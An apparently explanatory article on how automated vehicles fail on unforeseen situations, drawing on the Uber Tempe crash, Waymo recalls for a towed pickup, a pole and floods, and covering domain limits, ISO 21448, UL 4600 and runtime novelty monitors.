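# Unforeseen Objects and Software Updates in Autonomous Vehicles

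## How an automated vehicle is specified and where the gaps arise

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving within stated limits, without a human driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, uses such a system to run driverless taxis in several American cities, and delivery robots and warehouse vehicles work on similar principles. Many of these machines operate in places their designers do not control, where a tow truck might drag a pickup backwards down the road or children might come out of school between parked cars. An unforeseen situation is an object, a condition or a combination for which the system's specification prescribes no response or a wrong one. Most kinds are rare, but there are many of them, and engineers call them collectively the long tail. When one leads to a crash, the maker usually changes the software of every vehicle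 in the fleet.

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the difference between Levels 2 and 4 matters most here. At Level 2, the human driver must watch the road all the time and correct the software's mistakes. At Level 4, the system drives without human supervision, and if it cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. A Level 4 vehicle works only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its maker designed it. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4. Test vehicles being developed for Level 4 often carry a human operator who is supposed to catch mistakes, as did the Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

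### From sensors to steering

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a chain of modules that runs from the sensors to the steering and brakes. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) deliver raw data. Perception software turns the data into a model of the surroundings that gives each object's position, speed and class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a path, commonly by assigning each candidate penalties for things like passing close to an object or braking hard, and taking the one with the lowest total. Control software turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

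An advantage of the chain is that a maker can replace one module and recheck only that module, not the whole car. This requires fixed interfaces between modules, and it also relies on the large assumption that each module performs to its specification.

An automated vehicle may also detect what is on the road without understanding what it means. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which the perception software marks much the same stretch of road as free. In the first, on a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, the car may use the free space. The second is a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons end. Children may step out between parked cars there, and the legal speed may be too fast. How the car should drive also depends on whether it is a school day or a holiday. Ullrich and colleagues judge that human drivers are still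 better at combining such details.

Prediction and planning are also hard to separate. A car tends to drive aggressively if its software predicts how other drivers will react to its plan, and hesitantly if the predictions leave that plan out. Developers therefore pass information in both directions between the two modules. Ullrich and colleagues warn that checking modules one at a time can then miss problems, because every value passed between them can be permissible while the loop as a whole produces bad behaviour.

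### What counts as the specification

The specification of an automated vehicle is everything that fixes how the vehicle should behave. It includes written requirements and traffic law, but much of it is in the software, the map and the training data. The list of object classes determines which kinds of object the software can distinguish. The prediction software determines which motions are treated as possible for each class, and the planning costs determine how bad it is to hit a plastic bag compared with a wall. The map determines where the road ends. For a component trained on examples, the training data mostly take the place of written requirements. A gap can occur in any of these parts.

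*Safe AI* (2022) uses the term *semantic gap* for a discrepancy between a system's intended function and its specified one. The paper traces such gaps to three sources: a complex and unpredictable operating environment, a system that is itself complex and unpredictable, and the transfer to the machine of decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement. The last source is easy to overlook. For example, no driving manual tells people to avoid utility poles, because no learner needs the instruction.

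When analysing a crash, it helps to identify the step at which the car went wrong. The car may fail to detect an object, misidentify it, mispredict its movement, or get all of these right and still choose the wrong response. Each failure needs its own repair. The three cases below each mainly illustrate one of these failures, although the Tempe crash involved more than one.

### Tempe, March 2018: a woman pushing a bicycle

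At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS) struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, includes a timeline of how the software classified her.

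| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Static and next lane, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
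| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but two design rules kept the software from working out that she was crossing. First, whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been and treated it as new. Each change therefore erased the sideways movement that would have shown that she was crossing. Second, the software gave most classes a typical goal, so it expected a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane, but it gave no goal to an object of class "other" and treated it as stationary. It also gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still project a crossing path from such a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it had classed her as a pedestrian continually, and it never classed her as one.

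The car had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of collision and travelling at just under 45 mph. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, increasing at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Under those limits, the stopping distance works out to about 42 metres.

When the software did recognise an emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it waited one second before emergency braking. Uber had programmed this pause, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the pause, the system would sound an alert and slow the car only gently. It was not programmed to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had specified this behaviour deliberately, relying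 on the human operator to step in. The NTSB found that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, so the software gap only partly explains the death.

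The people involved had foreseen the situation. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions. Uber trained operators to expect this but did not build the knowledge into its software.

The NTSB's wording is inconsistent on one point. In the factual chapter, the NTSB says the software did not class the woman as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. In the analysis, it treats the failure to identify her, the discarded history and the lack of a goal for crossing midblock as three separate causes. The analysis fits the described design better, since the software assigned the class first and the goal afterwards.

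Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow a pedestrian to be assigned the goal of crossing anywhere. It also removed action suppression. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself and used the crash that had prompted many of the changes.

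### Phoenix, December 2023: a pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was wrongly driving straight along the shared centre turn lane of a road in Phoenix, Arizona. It was towing a pickup backwards and at an angle, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup in the same position. Neither Waymo car had a rider, the relative speeds were low, and nobody was hurt.

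Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), a post on the company blog, attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. Waymo's formal account, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), states that the defect arose when the rearmost axle of the towed vehicle had a large steering angle, so that the vehicle stayed at an angle to the truck instead of following in its track. Manufacturers use a Part 573 report to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, of a safety defect. In US law, a recall is the notice and remedy of such a defect, and the remedy may be only new software.

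Waymo entered "not reported" in the form's field for the cause, so outsiders can only infer the mechanism. A vehicle's body and wheels normally show where it is about to go, but this pickup was being towed and moved in a direction neither pointed. A prediction model that relies on orientation would predict that the pickup would move along its own axis, out of the lane or further into it, and would keep predicting this however long the pickup did otherwise. Whatever the details, the software had detected the pickup but failed to predict its motion correctly.

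Waymo called such a configuration "exceptionally rare" without publishing a figure. The claim is believable, since its cars had by then driven over 10 million miles without a human driver. Yet two of them hit the same truck within minutes. Human drivers misjudge an odd load individually, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, and Waymo estimated that all 444 recalled vehicles had the defect. A very rare situation can therefore cause a collision with every car in the fleet that passes while it lasts. Waymo finished updating the recalled vehicles on 12 January 2024.

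### Phoenix, May 2024: a utility pole

The next case is the strangest of the three because it involves a utility pole, one of the most ordinary objects on an American street. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix when it pulled over in an alley and drove into a pole at 8 mph. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) describes wooden poles along both sides of the alley, standing at road level rather than on a kerb, and yellow stripes marking the path for vehicles.

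In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) the company listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole lay in the car's intended path, for instance during a pullover.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

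Waymo did not define the damage score on the form, but it evidently represents how much harm a collision with the object would do. A low score makes sense for a drifting bag, which a car should not brake hard to avoid. A low score for a pole lets the planner treat a path through the pole as acceptable. The perception system had detected something there, since it gave the pole a score, and prediction was not at fault, because a pole does not move. The failure was in the choice of response, although the wrong score behind that choice came from the perception module.

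The other three conditions help explain how the error could persist. Where the map had a hard edge, the car would keep away from the pole because of the edge. Where a bin or a parked car stood beside the pole, the car would steer round that object. In normal driving down the middle of the road, the pole was not in the way. In all three cases the car behaved correctly for reasons unrelated to how it treated poles, so a test drive that passed a thousand poles this way would not have revealed the error.

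Waymo updated the software and the map on all 672 vehicles at the depot. The software update improved the response to poles and similar permanent objects, and the map update added the missing edges. Either would probably have prevented this collision, but only the software update deals with a pole that the map-makers miss.

### Why the list is never complete

The sensors detected the object in all three of these crashes. In Tempe, the radar detected the woman from more than 100 metres away, and better sensors alone would not have prevented the collisions with the pickup and the pole. Three crashes are too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs, and cars do sometimes fail to detect objects.

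Two of the three were arguably plain engineering failures. People cross roads where they like and alleys have poles in them, and a better checklist would have included both. The NTSB took a similar view of Tempe, saying that anyone who tests in a city should anticipate pedestrians crossing midblock. But it is hard to know when a checklist is long enough. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) observes that, in software generally, obvious-looking requirements may stay unstated until an implementation violates them. To certify that nothing is missing, one would have to show that in every situation the system can meet, its requirements permit exactly the behaviours that responsible people would accept. Listing the situations is not enough, because the world keeps changing. A formal substitute for human judgement would have to handle unfamiliar cases and revise its verdicts as evidence comes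 in, as people do, and nobody knows how to build one. Testing and road experience reduce the number of missing requirements but do not prove that none remain.

The argument that a specification cannot be proved complete leaves open how much danger remains after careful work. Such a specification could still be good enough in practice, but that is also difficult to measure. Autonomous systems run for years in surroundings that, according to *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), designers can hardly anticipate in full and that keep changing during operation. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) reports no publicly documented metric for how much of a behavioural specification a set of test scenarios covers. Companies may have internal metrics, but outsiders have no common measure to distinguish a maker that has tested 90 per cent of what matters from one that has tested half.

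Trained components make the problem worse because engineers use them for tasks that cannot be fully specified. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles assumes each component's behaviour has been completely specified, so that engineers can check each stage of the work against the one before. The paper uses pedestrian recognition to show where this assumption fails. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and evidence suggests that people cannot define such categories by rules alone and need examples as well. Partial rules are possible. For instance, if a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, the software can discard taller candidates. But no set of such rules adds up to a definition, so developers train a model on examples instead of writing a complete specification.

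*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) states, "A training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification." A training set holds only some of the inputs that the vehicle will meet, with no guarantee that they are representative, and even a representative set may contain few dangerous cases because those are rare. Training also does not verify the model, which is correct by construction only with respect to its training examples. Repairing the system by retraining it adds another difficulty, because a small change to the data can produce a model with a very different internal structure, which makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse.

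The same reasoning applies outside road traffic. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. They note that in most cases engineers use learned models because the operating domain is hard to specify. Removing the learned component would remove the function, but keeping it leaves engineers without a complete specification to check it against. For the most safety-critical functions, Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data could lower the error rate enough, and they wanted other safeguards around the model.

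### Four views on coping with the gaps

The people who build, study and regulate these vehicles disagree about which safeguards to rely on most. Some would limit where, when and how fast the vehicle drives, so that it meets fewer situations outside its specification. Others would have the vehicle detect unfamiliar situations as it drives, and slow down, stop or ask a human for help. Others are more permissive. They accept that the fleet will meet rare situations on the road, and rely on recording what goes wrong and repairing the software for every vehicle. The most ambitious hope to build models that generalise well enough to respond sensibly to objects and events they were never trained on.

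## The case for limiting where the vehicle may drive

Engineers who favour limits accept that nobody can write a complete specification for the open world, so they propose restricting the vehicle to a part of it where a nearly complete one is possible. An automated parking system in a closed garage has to handle ramps, pillars, parked cars and pedestrians. Its designers need no rules for school buses or snowploughs, because neither goes there.

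The best argument for limiting where a vehicle may drive is that the limit also covers situations nobody has thought of. Engineers can fix a software flaw only after they find it, but a ban on driving in snow avoids every hazard that snow brings, including those no engineer has identified. If Uber had tested only on roads closed to pedestrians, its software would still have assigned no goal to someone crossing midblock, but nobody would have died because of that flaw.

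Lower speeds also help. The car still meets odd situations, but it has more room for mistakes. Under the braking limits that Uber used in Tempe, a car travelling at 10 km/h, a jogging pace, would stop in about 2 metres instead of 42. It could misjudge an object until the object was only a few metres away and still stop in time.

Restrictions also make testing more informative, since a given number of test drives covers a larger share of a small domain than of a large one. An operator can also keep its cars off certain roads within hours, while new driving software may take weeks to write and check.

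### What a domain contains

The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from J3016, the SAE standard that also sets out the levels of automation. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes the 2018 edition, which defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on place, weather and time, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. For example, a maker could require a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Two automated cars on the same street can have different domains because each domain is defined for a particular system. A maker that includes heavy rain in the domain is claiming to have designed the car for heavy rain, but still has to show that the car can drive safely in it.

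ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard, provides a common vocabulary for describing a domain. It groups a domain's attributes under three headings. Scenery covers fixed surroundings, such as road types, junctions, bridges, tunnels and roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, dust and smoke, light, and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Regulators can use this shared list to compare two makers' domains line by line, but the standard does not limit how broad a domain may be.

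Real domains can be very wide. Waymo described its domain in an *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) sent to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved the domain in November 2025.

| Attribute | Waymo's approved domain in California |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types that its services can reach, including freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
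| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | All hours of the day and night |
| Area | Marked parts of Northern and Southern California |

Only the snow clause and the map exclude anything. The domain still includes everything else in the open world, such as tow trucks and utility poles, so it hardly fits the argument for choosing a part of the world that engineers can nearly specify. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the DMV narrowed the domain in November 2026 by barring Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites.

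Waymo applies tighter limits through what it calls dynamic operating parameters. It may restrict some or all of its cars at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather, and it may change these limits at any time. The filing doesn't give their current values, so the public can look up the outer boundary but not the limits in force on a particular night. If a car encounters conditions outside its current limits, the ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable and usually stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip safely.

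### Finding the dangerous conditions: ISO 21448

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard that Salay and colleagues examined, covers malfunctions such as a failed circuit or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the hazards that remain when everything works as built, a subject called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

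ISO 21448 attributes such a hazard to a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in what the sensors and algorithms can do. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that makes the insufficiency dangerous. In the Phoenix alley, the insufficiency was the low damage score that Waymo's software gave to a pole, and the triggering conditions were the other items on Waymo's list, such as the missing road edge on the map. Engineers can repair the insufficiency, or they can limit the domain to keep the car away from the triggering conditions.

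The standard organises the work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers describe the intended function, the domain and the known limits of the sensors and algorithms.
2. They identify the harm that the function could cause, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and set criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
3. They search for insufficiencies and for the conditions that would trigger them.
4. They reduce the risks they have found by improving the design or restricting the function, for example with a lower speed or a smaller domain.
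5. They test the known scenarios to check that the changes work.
6. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios with long road tests, randomised simulations and similar methods.
7. They decide whether the remaining risk meets the criteria. After release they watch the vehicles in service and go back to the earlier steps when something new turns up.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, for example, search for triggering conditions in a self-parking system, in which a trained model detects obstacles and an emergency brake acts on the detections. They first draw a graph that links each of the system's abilities to the conditions it depends on, such as linking obstacle detection to the weather, the light and the angle of the sun. Then they take a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind another object, and trace it back through a fault tree, a diagram of the causes that can produce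 an event, alone or together. They attach measurable conditions to the ends of the branches, including rain, fog and snow, which affect detection, and a wet or gravelly surface, which affects braking.

The method makes the engineers' assumptions easy to inspect, but it sets no limit for a condition that nobody on the team has added to the tree.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them. Waymo's collisions with the towed pickup would belong in the unknown and hazardous area, assuming that its engineers had not thought of such a load beforehand.

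| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pickup towed straight behind its truck | A pickup towed at an angle, after the collisions but before the repair |
| **Unknown** | An odd load that nobody has considered but that the car would avoid | A pickup towed at an angle, before the collisions |

Analysis and exploratory testing move scenarios from the bottom row to the top. Design changes then move the known hazardous scenarios to the left, and developers repeat the cycle until they can argue that few hazardous scenarios remain in either row. Narrowing the domain instead removes scenarios from the table altogether. If Waymo does not drive in snow, it does not need to find out which snowy scenes would confuse its software.

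Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios, so developers can only estimate how often the vehicle encounters one. Suppose hazardous events occur independently at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/λ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such events occur less than once in 10 million miles, a maker therefore needs to drive about 30 million miles without one.

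The test miles also have to resemble the miles the service will drive. Thirty million mostly dry miles are weak evidence of how a vehicle will handle floods. A narrow domain makes this easier because test conditions can match service conditions more closely. Waymo's California domain makes it hard because it allows driving in all rain on all roads.

### What UL 4600 adds

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards and testing organisation, first published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. ISO 21448 describes a process, whereas UL 4600 covers the safety case that a maker must be able to present at the end. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

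The maker has to argue that its description of the domain covers every aspect of the surroundings that matters to safety. The maker must also show that the vehicle stays acceptably safe when it leaves the domain unintentionally, as when fog forms during a trip. A written description is not enough for this, because the vehicle has to detect the fog.

UL 4600 also contains long lists of hazards and conditions for developers and assessors to consider. These lists help them catch ordinary oversights, such as the pole in the alley, but they cannot be complete either. The standard also requires makers to track indicators that show when an assumption in the safety case has failed in service. If a maker argues that flood warnings will arrive before its cars reach the water, it should count how often a car reaches the water first. UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate, so a great deal depends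 on the quality of the argument and on the assessor who reviews it.

### How a vehicle can tell that it is leaving its domain

A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails. To monitor a domain, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance write each limit as a comparison between an attribute and a number, and the monitor fills in the attribute's actual value at the current time and place. The car is inside its domain as long as every comparison holds. In their list of attributes, heavy rain begins at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the densest class of fog means visibility below 60 metres. Besides this yes-or-no check, they propose combining the measured conditions with the uncertainties of the model and its data to compute how far to trust the obstacle detector at that moment.

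The check can be no more reliable than the measurements it uses. A car can measure its speed and the time, and it can compare its position with the edge of the permitted area on its map. It can also reject routes that leave the area before setting off.

Weather is harder because it varies over short distances. In *What's in the forecast* (2022), Waymo notes that weather stations are usually at airports, and that conditions at San Francisco's airport can differ considerably from those in the city's Sunset district. Waymo therefore uses its cars as weather stations. Their cameras, radar and lidar respond to raindrops and fog, and Waymo calibrated these signals against dedicated visibility sensors to measure visibility numerically. It combines readings from many cars into a map that shows fog moving in from the ocean, and it says the cars can detect drizzle that the National Weather Service's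 local radar misses. The post gives no error rates, but anyone can test a car's readings against an instrument because rain and fog are physical quantities.

Standing water is even harder, because the danger depends mostly on its depth and current, which are hard to judge from the surface. An unfamiliar object on the road has no natural unit of measurement. To check that nothing unfamiliar is ahead, the car would need software that detects things it wasn't trained to recognise, a task called out-of-distribution detection. A monitor that compares conditions with limits can report a clear, dry afternoon on a permitted street while the car approaches a pickup that is moving sideways.

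Choosing the limits is also harder than checking them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits by fitting a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no comparisons, to simulated drives. One resulting rule places driving at more than about 57 km/h in heavy rain inside the domain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres. Another rule places it outside when the air is clearer and everything else is the same. If the rules express fog as visibility in metres, as the list of attributes does, this difference more likely reflects a quirk of the simulated drives than a fact about parking cars. Engineers would have to review limits learned this way before relying on them.

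### San Antonio, April 2026: a flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The flood swept the car into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026), an insurance news site.

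As with the pole, the software had detected the hazard and chosen the wrong response. Waymo said that on higher-speed roads the software tended to slow but not stop for a flooded lane that the car might be unable to cross. It left the cause field on the form blank. Waymo's engineers may have made the software less likely to stop on fast roads because a stopped car may be hit from behind, but this is a guess.

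The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of a flooded, higher-speed road. The company told FOX 7 Austin about stricter operations during intense rain and limited access to areas prone to flash floods (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). The new limits covered all 3,791 affected vehicles by the end of 20 April, whereas the software repair after the collisions with the towed pickup had taken a month. The comparison is rough, since the earlier repair changed how the software predicted motion, but it shows that an operator can restrict where and when a fleet drives much faster than it can repair the software.

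Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the flood. The company defined the recalled product as its fifth- and sixth-generation ADS "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". In the filing, Waymo listed only operating limits and maps as the interim remedy, though some news reports called it a software update. Waymo did not claim there that the cars had become better at responding to water in front of them.

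In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA recorded the limits as an interim remedy, marked the final one "Remedy Not Supplied" and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report. There is no public sign that a final remedy has followed, though Waymo may have filed an amended report that the press did not notice. On 23 November 2026 the Los Angeles Times still mentioned only the added weather constraints and Waymo's statement that it was working on further software safeguards.

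### When the surprise comes inside the domain

Critics object that a domain is a list of conditions, and a surprise can occur while all of them hold. The cases from Phoenix support them. No limit on weather, speed or hours would have kept Waymo's cars away from the angled pickup, and only a ban on alleys would have kept them away from the pole. Limits should work much better against floods, because floods usually follow heavy rain and forecasters issue warnings.

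The new limits were first seriously tested on 20 May 2026, a month after Waymo introduced them, when a storm flooded streets in Atlanta and stopped several of its cars. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that one vehicle needed recovery and "a handful" of others were held up for a while. Its flood measures were in place, but the streets flooded before the National Weather Service had sent an advisory. Waymo said such alerts were one of several inputs to its weather monitoring.

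A videographer for the newspaper was riding in one of the cars when it got stuck three times. First it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. Then it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars were getting through on the left. This is one passenger's account, and Waymo said that the car eventually went on without a tow. But it suggests that once the weather controls had failed to keep the car off the road, the car dealt poorly with water. The first incident is a particular problem for the theory of domains, because the car got stuck while attempting the kind of safe stop that is supposed to protect it outside its limits.

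Waymo had timely warning of the storm that flooded San Francisco on 18 November. It had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars in service, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). Downtown received 58.7 millimetres of rain that day, close to the average for all of November. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m., but the mayor said that at least five of its cars had stopped in flooded streets. CBS News's *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described one car that blocked an intersection and another that was disabled on a flooded boulevard.

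Defenders of limits can reply that Waymo had drawn these limits too late and too loosely. It had relied on official alerts in Atlanta and kept part of its fleet running in San Francisco. Withdrawing every car as soon as heavy rain was likely would have kept them all out of floods, whatever their software would have done there. Waymo took this step five days later, when more storms were forecast. It suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November and announced that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads."

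Defenders can also say that critics ask too much, since limits are meant to make dangerous encounters rarer, not to eliminate them. This is reasonable but hard to check, because outsiders see only the failures and Waymo has not published how many flooded roads its limits kept its cars away from.

Wider safety margins also reduce service. In May, Waymo stopped carrying passengers in six cities after its cars had driven onto flooded roads, as Semafor reported in *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). A single cautious car can also block traffic, as one of Waymo's did in Austin that month at water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to witnesses cited by FOX 7 Austin. An operator that withdraws its cars whenever they might meet something they cannot assess will often suspend service, including in rain, when people may most want a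 taxi.

Wide margins also depend on knowing about the danger in advance. Snow and storms can be forecast, and maps show which roads are fast, but a road can also flood without warning. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer.

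## The case for detecting unfamiliar situations at run time

Weather limits cannot keep a car off a street flooded by a burst water main, because no forecast warns the operator. The car could still avoid the water if its software detected on arrival that the road looked unlike the roads in its training data. Supporters of this approach argue that a vehicle can respond safely to something it does not understand, as long as its software detects that the scene is unfamiliar. The car can then slow down, stop or ask a human for help.

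Developers cannot list every unfamiliar object, but they already have a large sample of familiar ones in the data they used to train the software. A runtime monitor can compare each new scene with that sample, so a single cautious response covers a mattress on a motorway as well as things that nobody has thought of. Unlike a limit on weather or speed, a monitor could in principle also have reacted to the angled pickup in Phoenix.

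Dario and colleagues separate two kinds of monitor that researchers often confuse. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input differs from the training data, while an out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the model is making an error, even when the input is familiar. The two can give different results, because a model may handle a new type of lorry correctly but miss an ordinary pedestrian.

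### Scoring how unfamiliar a scene is

Most novelty monitors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score usually comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces from the image or a small patch of it, rather than from raw pixels. Things that look alike get similar embeddings.

One family of scores measures distance. Suppose that the training patches of the class "road" have the average embedding μ, and that the matrix Σ records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new patch with embedding z is

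d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If the embedding were a single number, d would be the number of standard deviations between the patch and the average, and the score would be d squared. Tarmac one standard deviation away would score 1, and a piece of sofa five standard deviations away would score 25. The monitor computes the distance to every known class and keeps the smallest, so a patch counts as strange only if it is far from all of them.

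*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) uses a refined version. For each patch and each of 19 classes, the software takes the classifier's score and the distance to the nearest of 1,000 typical examples. From these it calculates the share of the class's own training patches that fit the class no better than the new patch does. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest share for any class, so it is high only when the patch fits every known class poorly.

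Energy scores use the raw outputs of a classifier. Ordinarily the software converts these outputs into percentages, but the conversion discards information. Outputs of 8, 1 and 0 for three classes give the first class 99.9 per cent, and so do outputs of 2, −5 and −6, because only the differences count. The network found much weaker evidence in the second case. The energy score keeps this information:

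E(x) = −log(e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … )

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the raw outputs. The first input has an energy of about −8 and the second about −2, and a higher energy means a less familiar input.

Reconstruction scores come from a network called an autoencoder, which compresses an image x, then rebuilds it as x̂. Developers train it only on ordinary scenes, so it should rebuild those more accurately than strange ones. The error ‖x − x̂‖² can therefore serve as the score. De Martino and colleagues note that such methods tend to give false alarms on complex or repetitive textures.

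Researchers compare these scores on photographs of roads with odd objects in them. They set the threshold so that the monitor flags 95 per cent of the pixels that belong to odd objects, then measure the share of ordinary pixels it also flags. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports that on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test set, plain classifier confidence flagged 10.36 per cent of the ordinary pixels, the Mahalanobis distance 11.24 per cent, and the paper's new method 0.06 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the error rate depends heavily on the photographs. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports 2.11 per cent for the same method on RoadAnomaly, a set of only 60 images.

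A car also needs to detect unfamiliar situations quickly. De Martino and colleagues' software originally processed about 4 frames a second on the kind of small computer that fits in a vehicle, against a target of 25. They moved the scoring from the main processor to the graphics processor, compiled the whole program for that hardware, and reached 75 frames a second. Speed is therefore probably not the main obstacle, although they measured speed on images shrunk to 640 pixels on the longer side and accuracy on full-resolution road scenes.

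### Rules about behaviour over time

A score for a single image can miss unusual movement. The pickup in Phoenix was recognizable as a pickup, but the software had failed to predict its direction of travel. Engineers can check for such movements with temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over a period of time.

Take the following rule: at least once in the last three steps, the software predicted an object's position to within 1 metre. If e is the prediction error in metres, signal temporal logic expresses the rule as

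◇[0,2] (1 − e ≥ 0)

The diamond means "at some time in the interval", and the interval runs from two steps ago to now. At each step, the monitor computes 1 − e and takes the largest of the last three values as the rule's margin. It raises an alarm when the margin becomes negative. The errors in the table are invented.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error e (metres) | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
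| 1 − e | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Margin of the rule | | | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The single bad prediction at step 2 doesn't trigger an alarm, but the third consecutive bad prediction, at step 6, does. The rule doesn't have to mention tow trucks because it applies to any object that keeps moving in a way the software failed to predict, which is roughly how Waymo described the pickup. Waymo has not published the data that would show whether such an alarm would have come in time.

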